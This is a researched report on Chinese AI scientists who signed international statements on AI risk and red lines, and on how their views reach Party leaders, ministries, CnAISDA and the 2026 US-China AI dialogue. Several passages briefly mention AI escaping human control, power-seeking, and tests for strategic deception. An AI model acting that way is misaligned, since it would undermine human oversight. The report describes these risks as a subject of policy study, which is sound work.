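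Unlike Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin has industry experience. He was president of Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Bengio, Yao and Zhang: Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Large-Scale Harm to Society"), the institute's report on the London meeting, describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for people who are not Chinese citizens. Foreign citizenship may lower the personal risk of signing, although a Chinese state university still employs him.

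Xue Lan is a policy scholar who heads Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and its Institute for AI International Governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. At the end of April 2026, he and Zeng Yi spoke about existential risk at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua covered the meeting in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) and published Xue's answers. He complained that international agreements on AI are fragmented. He also defended China's rules, saying that its multi-layered system "still has weaknesses and problems" but has supported balanced development. A government spokesperson could have said most of this, but probably would not have acknowledged the weaknesses.

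Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has diplomatic rather than technical authority. IDAIS lists her without a post, which is consistent with a retired official signing in a private capacity. She knows better than a professor would how the foreign ministry would read such a text, and she is unlikely to have signed one she expected the ministry to reject.

Several signatories have institutional ties to one another, so the lists represent fewer independent judgements than their length suggests. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote the paper on extreme risks. Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute and Zhang sits on it, according to Tsinghua University's announcement of the paper, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) ("Professor Xue Lan Joins 25 Experts in a Major *Science* Article"). Two of the Shanghai signatories, Xu Wei and He Tianxing,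 work at institutes that Yao directs.

### Zeng Yi at home and abroad

Zeng has explained his views to Chinese and foreign audiences for more than three years, so what he told each can be compared. In May 2023 the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* asked why he had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He replied that companies were rushing to build large models and few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought six months was too short to solve the problem but better than no preparation. The harms he described were mostly social, such as false information, the loss of trust, and people handing responsibility to tools that cannot bear it. He said the models of that time were information-processing tools that only looked intelligent.

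Zeng was much blunter at the UN Security Council in July 2023. He said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In an interview in March 2024 he suggested that superintelligence might see people as people see ants. MIRI quotes both remarks, and took the first from Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper that had printed the speech, so Chinese editors did not hide the stronger language he used abroad.

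By January 2026 Zeng was making a similar argument in *People's Daily*, which introduced him as head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reprinted excerpts in English a month later. Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a tool of roughly human ability with wide uses, from superintelligence, which he expects to be conscious and hard to understand. He argues that a superintelligence would be so capable that small differences between its goals and human values could grow into catastrophe. Developers currently teach models values by having people rate their answers. Zeng thinks this method would probably fail on a superintelligence, and he would rather have the system develop empathy and moral intuition of its own.

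One weakness in Zeng's case is that a system could be dangerous without being conscious, and he gives no test to distinguish real empathy from a good imitation. His practical advice is clearer. He says that it is better to "slow down a bit", that developers should not lower safeguards to gain performance, that countries should avoid an arms race, and that those with the most advanced AI bear the greatest responsibility.

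That is milder than a prohibition. China Daily's introduction mentions the open letter of October 2025, puts the word "prohibition" in quotation marks and calls it temporary, but omits that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed. Zeng praises China's Global AI Governance Initiative and criticises no Chinese laboratory in the excerpts. At the Sanders event three months later, he said nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough, or a practical way to do it. The two messages are compatible, but only the one in *People's Daily* came with praise for government policy.

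### Scientists and companies that stayed away

Gao Wen, who directs the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, did not sign, though he could easily have been among the signatories. He and Huang Tiejun wrote a 2021 paper with five others on the security risks of AGI, including the possibility of catastrophe. They traced the risk to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an AI "consciousness" that escapes control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter Logogram, calls the paper one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI but criticizes its remedies as muddled. In one passage, Gao and his co-authors recommend evolving human values in software, then say that this would be extremely difficult and that only copying a whole brain would work.

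By 2024 Gao was describing AGI as distant, and his name is on none of the four IDAIS lists. He may still believe that AGI would be catastrophic. A long timeline does not rule out signing, since Huang, who has consistently expected AGI around 2045, signed both the pause letter and the Beijing red lines.

Huang's record also shows how little a signature can commit someone to. In a 2025 interview, he credited the pause letter with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram considers implausible. In the same interview, he argued that the right response to AI risk is to build stronger defences, not to slow development. BAAI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

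Zhou Bowen has not signed an IDAIS statement, although his Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host the 2025 dialogue and he attended it. Only two of his researchers signed. Yet Zhou argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, and Logogram ranks his laboratory among the most active in China on safety research. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, has not signed either. He said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, and later warned of catastrophe if machines develop a consciousness of their own. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, is also not on the lists of signatories. Concordia AI reported that he told that year's Shanghai conference that AI which repeatedly improves itself could escape control. Counting signatures therefore understates the number of senior scientists who take loss of control seriously.

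Others were less worried. Alongside its interview with Zeng, *Wen Hui Bao* quoted Liang Zheng, the deputy head of Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Liang thought people had dealt with risky new technologies many times and need not worry too much. He compared intelligence to a ball and said large models had reached only its surface. Zhang Weiqiang, of the AI security company RealAI, attributed the models' wild statements to technical defects and dismissed talk of self-awareness. RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, nevertheless signed in Beijing and Shanghai. The company sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to take risk seriously, as well as any personal one.

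State institutions are divided too. An expert at a leading national security think tank warned in late 2025 that humans could lose control of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. *AI Safety in China #24* covered a state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority. In April 2026, scientific associations including the China Computer Federation issued a joint statement on AI governance. China Daily reported that they endorsed safety in general terms and the official formula of balancing development with security. Such an endorsement is far from a list of things that no AI may do.

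Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek signed any of the four IDAIS statements, and Baidu's only link to them is its former president. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted at the start of October that Alibaba had publicly embraced superintelligence. Less than three weeks later, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

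### What students and researchers think

The signatories have not persuaded most of their own students. In April 2024, five weeks after the Beijing meeting, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. They recruited the students through message boards open only to current students and paid each up to 20 yuan (about $2.80).

Eighty per cent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. Only 17% agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed, and misaligned AI came last when they ranked possible causes of human extinction. Forty-three per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months and 35% favoured one, whereas American polls a year earlier had found between 51% and 61% in favour. But the students apparently considered existential risk serious, even if unlikely, because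 it received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance, when they ranked the dangers of AI itself.

About 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both positions are consistent with the signatories' demands for oversight. But they also match official policy, and students may have answered cautiously because they had to give a WeChat account to get paid. The results on the pause and on extinction are probably more reliable, because there was no obvious official answer to repeat. The survey doesn't represent the Chinese public, since the sample came from China's two most selective universities.

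Zeng's research centre obtained similar results from a different Chinese sample. About 27% supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, the demand he had signed, while 91% supported mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in public services. In another survey by the centre, of students and scholars in AI-related fields, 76% thought that "strong AI", a term that covers both AGI and superintelligence, could be achieved. Most did not expect it before 2050, which gives them little reason to campaign against it now. Corvino and Li cite both surveys without giving sample sizes.

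### Conviction or permission

A signature may express a personal belief for which the signatory accepts some risk. It may also, or instead, show that the authorities tolerate the statement or find it useful.

The best evidence of conviction is that some of these people raised the subject before it was fashionable and without a foreign audience. In 2015, Huang wrote in Chinese about machines that might surpass the human brain, and was unsure whether they would be angels or devils. Logogram relies mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches at domestic events with no English publicity, and concludes that the warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. The newsletter suggests that some latecomers may want to join a global class of far-sighted experts, and considers this motive more likely where a scientist's interest is recent and shallow.

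The scientists' choice of subject is also hard to explain as flattery. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) observes that Chinese regulators still concentrate on politically sensitive content rather than on AI that escapes human control. A scientist who wanted only to please them would have worked on censorship. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes a CAC standard for such work. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024 helped to write the standard. Alex Colville, a researcher at the project, cites this as a reason to doubt that Chinese and Western signatories mean the same thing by AI safety.

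His objection is stronger against companies than against professors. Zhipu signed the domestic pledge, and its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. When Colville's group asked a Zhipu model about democratisation in Taiwan, the answer was that no such process existed. The company may sincerely fear AI that copies itself, but it has to satisfy the censors before it can sell anything in China. A general promise of *anquan* from Zhipu could therefore mean almost anything, whereas the Beijing red lines are specific enough that the word's double meaning causes little confusion.

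There is plenty of evidence for official tolerance. IDAIS reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing, although the organisers have an interest in saying so. Tsinghua's policy school published a full Chinese translation of the *Science* paper within a week of its publication. Tsinghua University announced the London signatures in both Chinese and English, and the English notice names a reviewer as well as a writer and an editor. In January 2026, China Daily's *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Chinese and American scholars had called for an international consensus at the project's launch.

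This publicity weakens the idea that signing took courage. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin supported a prohibition in October 2025, travelled to London to sign another statement the following April, and then appeared in their university's news. There is no sign that either suffered for it, though they could not have been sure of that beforehand, especially since a prohibition would apply to Chinese companies too. But *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the organisers, quotes Stuart Russell, who also signed, describing the demand as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin could have given the same explanation to anyone in Beijing who objected.

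The limits on speech are easier to see in what the signatories leave out. In the statements and interviews described here, none of them calls a Chinese laboratory reckless, and Xue and Zeng both credit the government's approach. According to Logogram, experts have the most freedom while the leadership is undecided, as it mostly has been on AI risk. Permission therefore cannot explain why Huang signed the pause letter and Gao apparently did not, or why Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting without signing. Belief, invitations, business interests and caution are all possible reasons. Outsiders also cannot count the scientists who wanted to sign but whose Party secretary advised against it.

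## How the scientists reach decision-makers

Chinese scientists put their views on AI risk to officials by sitting on ministry committees, lecturing the Party's leaders, writing confidential reports, inviting officials to their own meetings and working in state-linked laboratories that test models. Since February 2025 some of them have also led the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Published records often confirm that a scientist had access to officials but rarely show what an official did differently afterwards, so claims of influence mostly rest on timing, similar wording or what insiders have told researchers.

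| Route | Who speaks | To whom | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry committee | Appointed scholars | The science ministry | Published principles and norms |
| Politburo study session | One invited expert | The Party's top leaders | A public summary of Xi's remarks |
| Confidential report | A scholar or academician | Officials at any level, up to Xi | A secret text, sometimes with a leader's instruction on it |
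| International dialogue | Chinese and foreign signatories | Officials who agree to meet them | A signed statement |
| State-linked laboratory | Its researchers | Ministries and regulators | Test results and policy papers |
| CnAISDA | Senior scholars from its members | Mainly foreign institutes and governments | Proposals and voluntary commitments |

### The science ministry's committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology takes advice on AI from a committee of outside experts. Xue Lan chaired it when it issued its ethical norms in 2021, and Zeng Yi is a member, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. This route is unusually well documented, because the scholars and the ministry they advised are named and the result is public.

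It may also have reached China's top leaders. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Sheehan finds that principles from the ministry's expert committees still influence the language of major documents, and gives Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 as an example. If he is right, Xue helped to put human control of AI into Chinese policy before he had signed any IDAIS statement. A Chinese ministry had published the idea two and a half years before the Beijing red lines, so it can't have originated with them.

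The science ministry has since lost much of its role in regulation, though. A reorganisation in 2023 made it the office of a Party commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. It now advises the leadership on the direction of science and has less to do with drafting rules. The ministry had pressed early for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive research fields, but the industry ministry took the lead when the government wrote these into a final regulation in 2025. Scholars on the science ministry's committee may therefore be closer to the top leaders than in 2021, but further from the officials who set rules for companies.

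### Lectures to the Politburo

The most direct route is a Politburo study session, where one expert lectures the Party's top leaders. Xi then tells the leaders what he wants done, and state media publish a summary of his remarks but not the lecture. The Politburo has held at least two sessions on AI, with lectures by Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, in April 2025.

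The two scientists known to have briefed the whole Politburo on AI therefore both come from outside the group that signed the IDAIS statements.

It is also hard to tell what either of them told the Politburo about risk. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, considers Gao's paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence notable partly because Gao had addressed the Politburo. But Gao published that paper in 2021, three years after the lecture. According to Concordia AI, Zheng first spoke publicly about frontier AI safety in July 2025, three months after his own lecture. Even then he gave it one slide of a talk about how AI systems learn to understand goals and make plans. The slide included his warning about self-improving AI and his argument that companies and countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.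 He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but he may also have taken up the subject because Xi had just raised it.

The leadership chooses the subject and the speaker, so an invitation is as much evidence of what the leaders already wanted to hear as of the lecturer's persuasiveness. Singer and colleagues suggest that Xi's remarks at the 2025 session may reflect the thinking of the people behind CnAISDA. That is possible, but Zheng is not one of the association's listed leaders, so if their ideas reached Xi, they probably did so by another route.

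### Confidential reports

One possible channel is the internal report, or *neican* (内参, "internal reference"). Scholars write these short papers for officials, and their universities, academies or think tanks send them upwards. A leader who wants action writes an instruction on the report and passes it to the responsible ministry. Academicians, the elected members of the two national academies of science and engineering, have an advantage because advising the state is part of the academies' job.

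The best-known success came in March 1986, when four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping to propose a national high-technology programme. Deng approved it within days, and the programme, known as 863 after the year and month, funded Chinese research for decades. The public knows about the letter because the government was later proud of it, but most such papers stay secret, including those that leaders ignore.

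Several of the AI scientists hold positions from which they could send a paper up to the leadership. Gao serves on several high-level advisory bodies on science and technology, and Xue advises the State Council from outside. Yao is an academician, and at least one letter of his has evidently reached Xi, since the official headline on Xi's 2024 letter about Yao's teaching calls it a reply (回信). This could be the most important route, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether Yao, Xue or anyone else has sent up a paper on red lines, or whether a rival has sent one arguing that such fears are a foreign distraction.

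### Officials at the scientists' meetings

In March 2024, the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to officials, and IDAIS reported that the officials were enthusiastic. This is evidence that the two groups talked, but not that the conversation had any effect. Hosts normally show distinguished guests polite enthusiasm, and the report doesn't establish whether anyone present wrote AI rules. The scientists wrote the document that came out of the meeting, and no official's name is on it.

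In July 2025, around the time of the fourth dialogue in Shanghai, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary. Chen sits on the Politburo and is a former president of Tsinghua, Yao's university. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

According to the official accounts, Hinton told the ministry that AI poses several safety risks and must stay under human control. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he talked about little else in public that week, but the accounts don't specify which risks they discussed. Both officials gave a standard reply that they could have given any visitor. Officials at this level would have received a Nobel laureate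 on what seems to have been his first trip to China, whatever he had come to say. Still, Yao attended a conversation with a Politburo member that touched on AI safety, and few scientists anywhere have that kind of access.

### Laboratories that test models and write papers

The scientists in most regular contact with regulators are probably those in state-linked laboratories. The industry ministry co-signs the internet regulator's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. Its China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), where the Shanghai signatory Wei Kai works, does a good part of that work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI also evaluate models, as does an institute that Zeng Yi directs for the Beijing municipality.

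These laboratories test for very different things, from answers that might harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT's safety benchmark, for example, has categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", the first of which resembles the Beijing red line on power-seeking. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that the results CAICT published for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. All fifteen models in the hallucination tests invented material more than 10% of the time. CAICT may not have run the other tests, or it may have given the results only to the ministry.

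The Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more open. It published its 2025 tests of dangerous capabilities, which it ran using Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute. Anyone can download Inspect, so the methods spread to China quite easily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in late 2025 by the Carnegie researchers who had studied CnAISDA, describes the work as a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little to test whether AI models deceive strategically or help with weapons.

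The scientists also write policy papers. In July 2024 the Shanghai laboratory and several other institutions published *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, with Xue as lead drafter. The paper proposed that governments treat the results of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods, pay for them, and share them through an international network of safety institutions. Two months later, participants at the IDAIS meeting in Venice gave their statement almost the same title, and Xue signed it.

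The idea that AI safety research should be a public good may not have reached the government, and if it did, it changed along the way. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good, but he linked this to helping poorer countries build up their own AI, which is different from sharing research on how to keep AI safe. Chinese diplomats have also long called many other things public goods.

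A laboratory that warns a ministry about a dangerous model has no power to stop a company from releasing it. A more immediate problem for the 2024 paper was that it proposed working through a network of safety institutions when China had no national institute that could join one.

### The contest to found a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. In June 2024, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took part in a safety panel at BAAI's annual conference. After his remarks, several Chinese panellists expressed enthusiasm for creating a Chinese institute.

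China also had a practical incentive to set up an AI safety institute. The Biden administration was planning the first meeting of an international network of such institutes for that November, and foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need one even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan. Scholars and technical experts who cared about safety began to press the government to create one, and through the late summer and autumn government agencies argued over which of them would run it.

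Several groups outside the ministries put themselves forward as China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites went up claiming to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Months then passed without an announcement about the institute.

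CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao directs, hosted the event. Fu Ying introduced the association there and in an English-language newspaper article, and called it China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates word for word as the name on Zeng's slide. Either the design was already settled by September, or the name came from Zeng's proposal while Tsinghua took the leading role. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

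### Members, backing and powers

The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) contains the fullest published list of founding members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The government avoided choosing between rival institutions by including most of them.

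CCID differs from the other organizations. It belongs to the industry ministry and has an arm that serves military industry. It also coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. It had taken little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for the industry bodies, or that it may be there to argue for development among many people who argue for safety.

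The association's name reflects the same balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this is deliberate, so that each audience sees the word it prefers first.

The proposals that CnAISDA presented in Paris draw heavily on the scientists' statements. The Beijing signatories had asked for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text of the Paris document asks for the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models (遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段), which is nearly a translation. It also calls for further scientific consensus on red lines, as the Venice signatories had. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警). The document omits the five red lines and replaces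 the demand for a third of AI research budgets with a request to spend more.

The scientists almost certainly influenced this text, because the association's leaders had signed the statements. But they were largely reusing their own ideas, and no ministry formally endorsed the proposals.

It is unclear how far the government backs the association. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not name the agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, the economic planning body, said publicly that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first confirmation from an official. Sheehan reports that he and others were told the association is under the NDRC, though not formally part of the government. The NDRC is therefore the most likely patron, but there is no published order, charter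 or budget line to prove it.

The association, CnAISDA, clearly lacks domestic powers. Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and it tests models from the leading companies. In late 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. Some of its members test models in their own names, but membership gives them no known right to demand access to a company's system. CnAISDA mostly serves as a point of contact for foreigners, although many observers had expected a supervisory institute after the Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision in July 2024.

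### What CnAISDA has done since

Its first big event was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the first of the conference's main sessions to be explicitly about safety. The speakers included an executive vice mayor of Shanghai, Huo of the NDRC, and Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT advises on policy and helps to set standards, so Yu's warning probably carries more weight inside the system than the same words from a professor.

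The plenary also produced a revised version of the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies first signed in December 2024. Five of the original six commitments are unchanged. The sixth, on frontier safety research, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields", which it does not define, and no longer mentions AI agents or robots. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international dialogues.

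Concordia AI counted five new signatories, including the phone maker Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE, on top of the original 17. AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. Both accounts can be true only if the organisers' website carried over the old signatures. The companies described how they keep the promises only in terms too general to show what any one of them does.

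A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting for more than 70 people at the same conference. Yao named three kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an AI system's safety is. Visitors came from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere, and foreign embassies sent their science officials. The Institute for AI International Governance, a co-host, mentions no Chinese officials among the participants, though some may have attended without being listed.

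CnAISDA may also have a competitor. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would in effect replace CnAISDA as China's main body for international work on AI safety. It has not done so formally, since the notice of the July 2026 meeting still describes CnAISDA as "representing China". But an intergovernmental organisation that the premier proposed has far more political weight than a network with no staff.

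### Why the state backed it

The most thorough study of CnAISDA is still the one Singer, Elmgren and Guest published for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. This is a sensible way to study an organisation built with little publicity, although people who help found an organisation tend to remember their own role as decisive.

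The study concludes that the state probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted China to have a place in international discussions, and less because it feared catastrophe. The summary says the support "likely" stems "primarily" from that wish, but the body says more cautiously that it "may stem in large part" from it.

The history fits the stronger version. The scholars' campaign gathered pace when China risked exclusion from an international network, and CnAISDA launched in Paris with a website in English. If the government had worried mainly about dangerous models at home, it would have started with a testing team, which CnAISDA did not get. Yao and Xue may still have been sincere. As successful policy entrepreneurs usually do, they seem to have attached their own aim to something the state already wanted. CnAISDA gave the state a representative and the scientists a platform, and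 its founding document called for scientific consensus on red lines.

As an early test of whether the platform gave the scientists influence at home, Singer and colleagues said they would watch how seriously top leaders took frontier safety at the July 2025 Shanghai conference and whether concrete commitments followed. Li Qiang opened the conference, as he had the year before, but according to Concordia AI the official summary of his speech contained little new on safety. The conference released an action plan with detailed proposals for emergency response and mutually recognised safety tests, but the plan named no agency to carry them out. The only commitments that followed were voluntary ones by companies. On this measure, the scientists had gained prominence by that summer but hardly any new rules.

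### The Chinese side in the 2026 dialogue

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI, and the governments, not the scientists, chose who would attend. The two countries had last held such talks in Geneva in May 2024. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side there, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sheehan lists the other Chinese participants in the order the Chinese side gave: the science ministry, the NDRC, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the agencies with technical responsibility for AI attended only in a supporting role.

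Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May 2026 to hold new talks on AI, which the foreign ministry announced on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Since then, economic officials have taken over on the Chinese side. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a delegation to New York on 20 September for trade talks with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later a commerce ministry spokesperson called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

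During Xi's state visit to Washington that same week, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round would be in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a grander name than Xinhua used (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

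On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the China–US AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would take part. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the "competent department" (主管部门), according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行?* (2026) ("When Will the First Meeting of the China–US AI Dialogue Be Held?"). Her answer implies that the foreign ministry is probably not in charge of the dialogue.

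He Lifeng has led the Chinese side in the only round of talks on record, and the commerce ministry has spoken for it in public. It is uncertain who serves under him. Sheehan had proposed the NDRC as a logical lead for the delegation, and expected the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead if the NDRC did not. He also mentions reports that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, helped arrange the talks. Sun Xiaobo was the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs in August, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). He would be an obvious choice for the delegation, but there is no public evidence that he is on it.

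Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have published a list of delegates.

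No signatory is known to have a seat, and none of the Chinese officials named above is on the IDAIS lists. But the signatories' colleagues have been working on the same agenda. In May, the day before Trump arrived, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, recommended exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected her advice and other scholars', and described such views as shaping the domestic debate without being official policy. Six months later, both of her proposals were on Bessent's list. Fu's centre and Xue's institute also helped run a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in July 2025, more than a year before the governments agreed to set up a channel.

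That suggests Xiao may have had some influence, but other people had the same idea. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommended incident reporting in the same month as Xiao, and rival powers have set up hotlines since the Cold War. Bessent wanted the alerts too, so the Chinese side may simply have accepted an American proposal.

The signatories' most direct route to the negotiations would be through the NDRC. He Lifeng, who leads the talks, was vice-chair and then chair of the commission between 2014 and 2022, and a protégé of his runs it now. If Sheehan's contacts are right that CnAISDA comes under the commission, a paper by Yao or Xue could reach He Lifeng through few intermediaries. No public record shows whether one has.

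## Tracing the scientists' language in Party and leadership texts

Official Chinese texts on AI contain two separate ideas about control. One is a requirement that AI stay "always under human control", which advisers to the science ministry set out in 2021 and Xi later adopted. The other is a warning that AI could escape control or threaten human survival. A Chinese vice minister endorsed a cautious version of that warning on China's behalf in Britain in 2023, and the Party's theory journal published a much blunter one in November 2026.

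An official can insist on the requirement without believing the warning, since a censor also wants AI under control.

### "Always under human control"

Senior leaders had called for "controllable" AI for years before 2021, but the word doesn't specify who should control it. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders were mainly concerned with national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee, which Xue Lan chaired, published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which specified human control. One of the six norms requires AI to be 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control").

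The same norm gives people the right to refuse an AI service, stop using it and shut the system down at any time. The committee was therefore thinking at least partly of ordinary users who don't want a product, and perhaps not at all of a machine that resists its operators. It addressed the norms to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, but set no penalty for ignoring them.

Xi adopted the phrase in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The English translation reads "always remains under human control", but the ten Chinese characters are identical to the earlier wording. The initiative shifts responsibility to developers, who must keep AI under control and make it easier to explain and predict. It drops the user's right to switch AI off.

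The initiative is a non-binding statement of foreign policy, but Chinese officials could from then on treat the phrase as Xi's own. It proposes tests graded by level of risk. MIRI also quotes its support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

Xi (2026) used the same ten characters in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, he asked all countries to keep AI under human control through laws, monitoring and emergency response. In the next sentence he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American export controls. He described the improvement of China's own rules as already under way, so the speech gave no ministry a new task.

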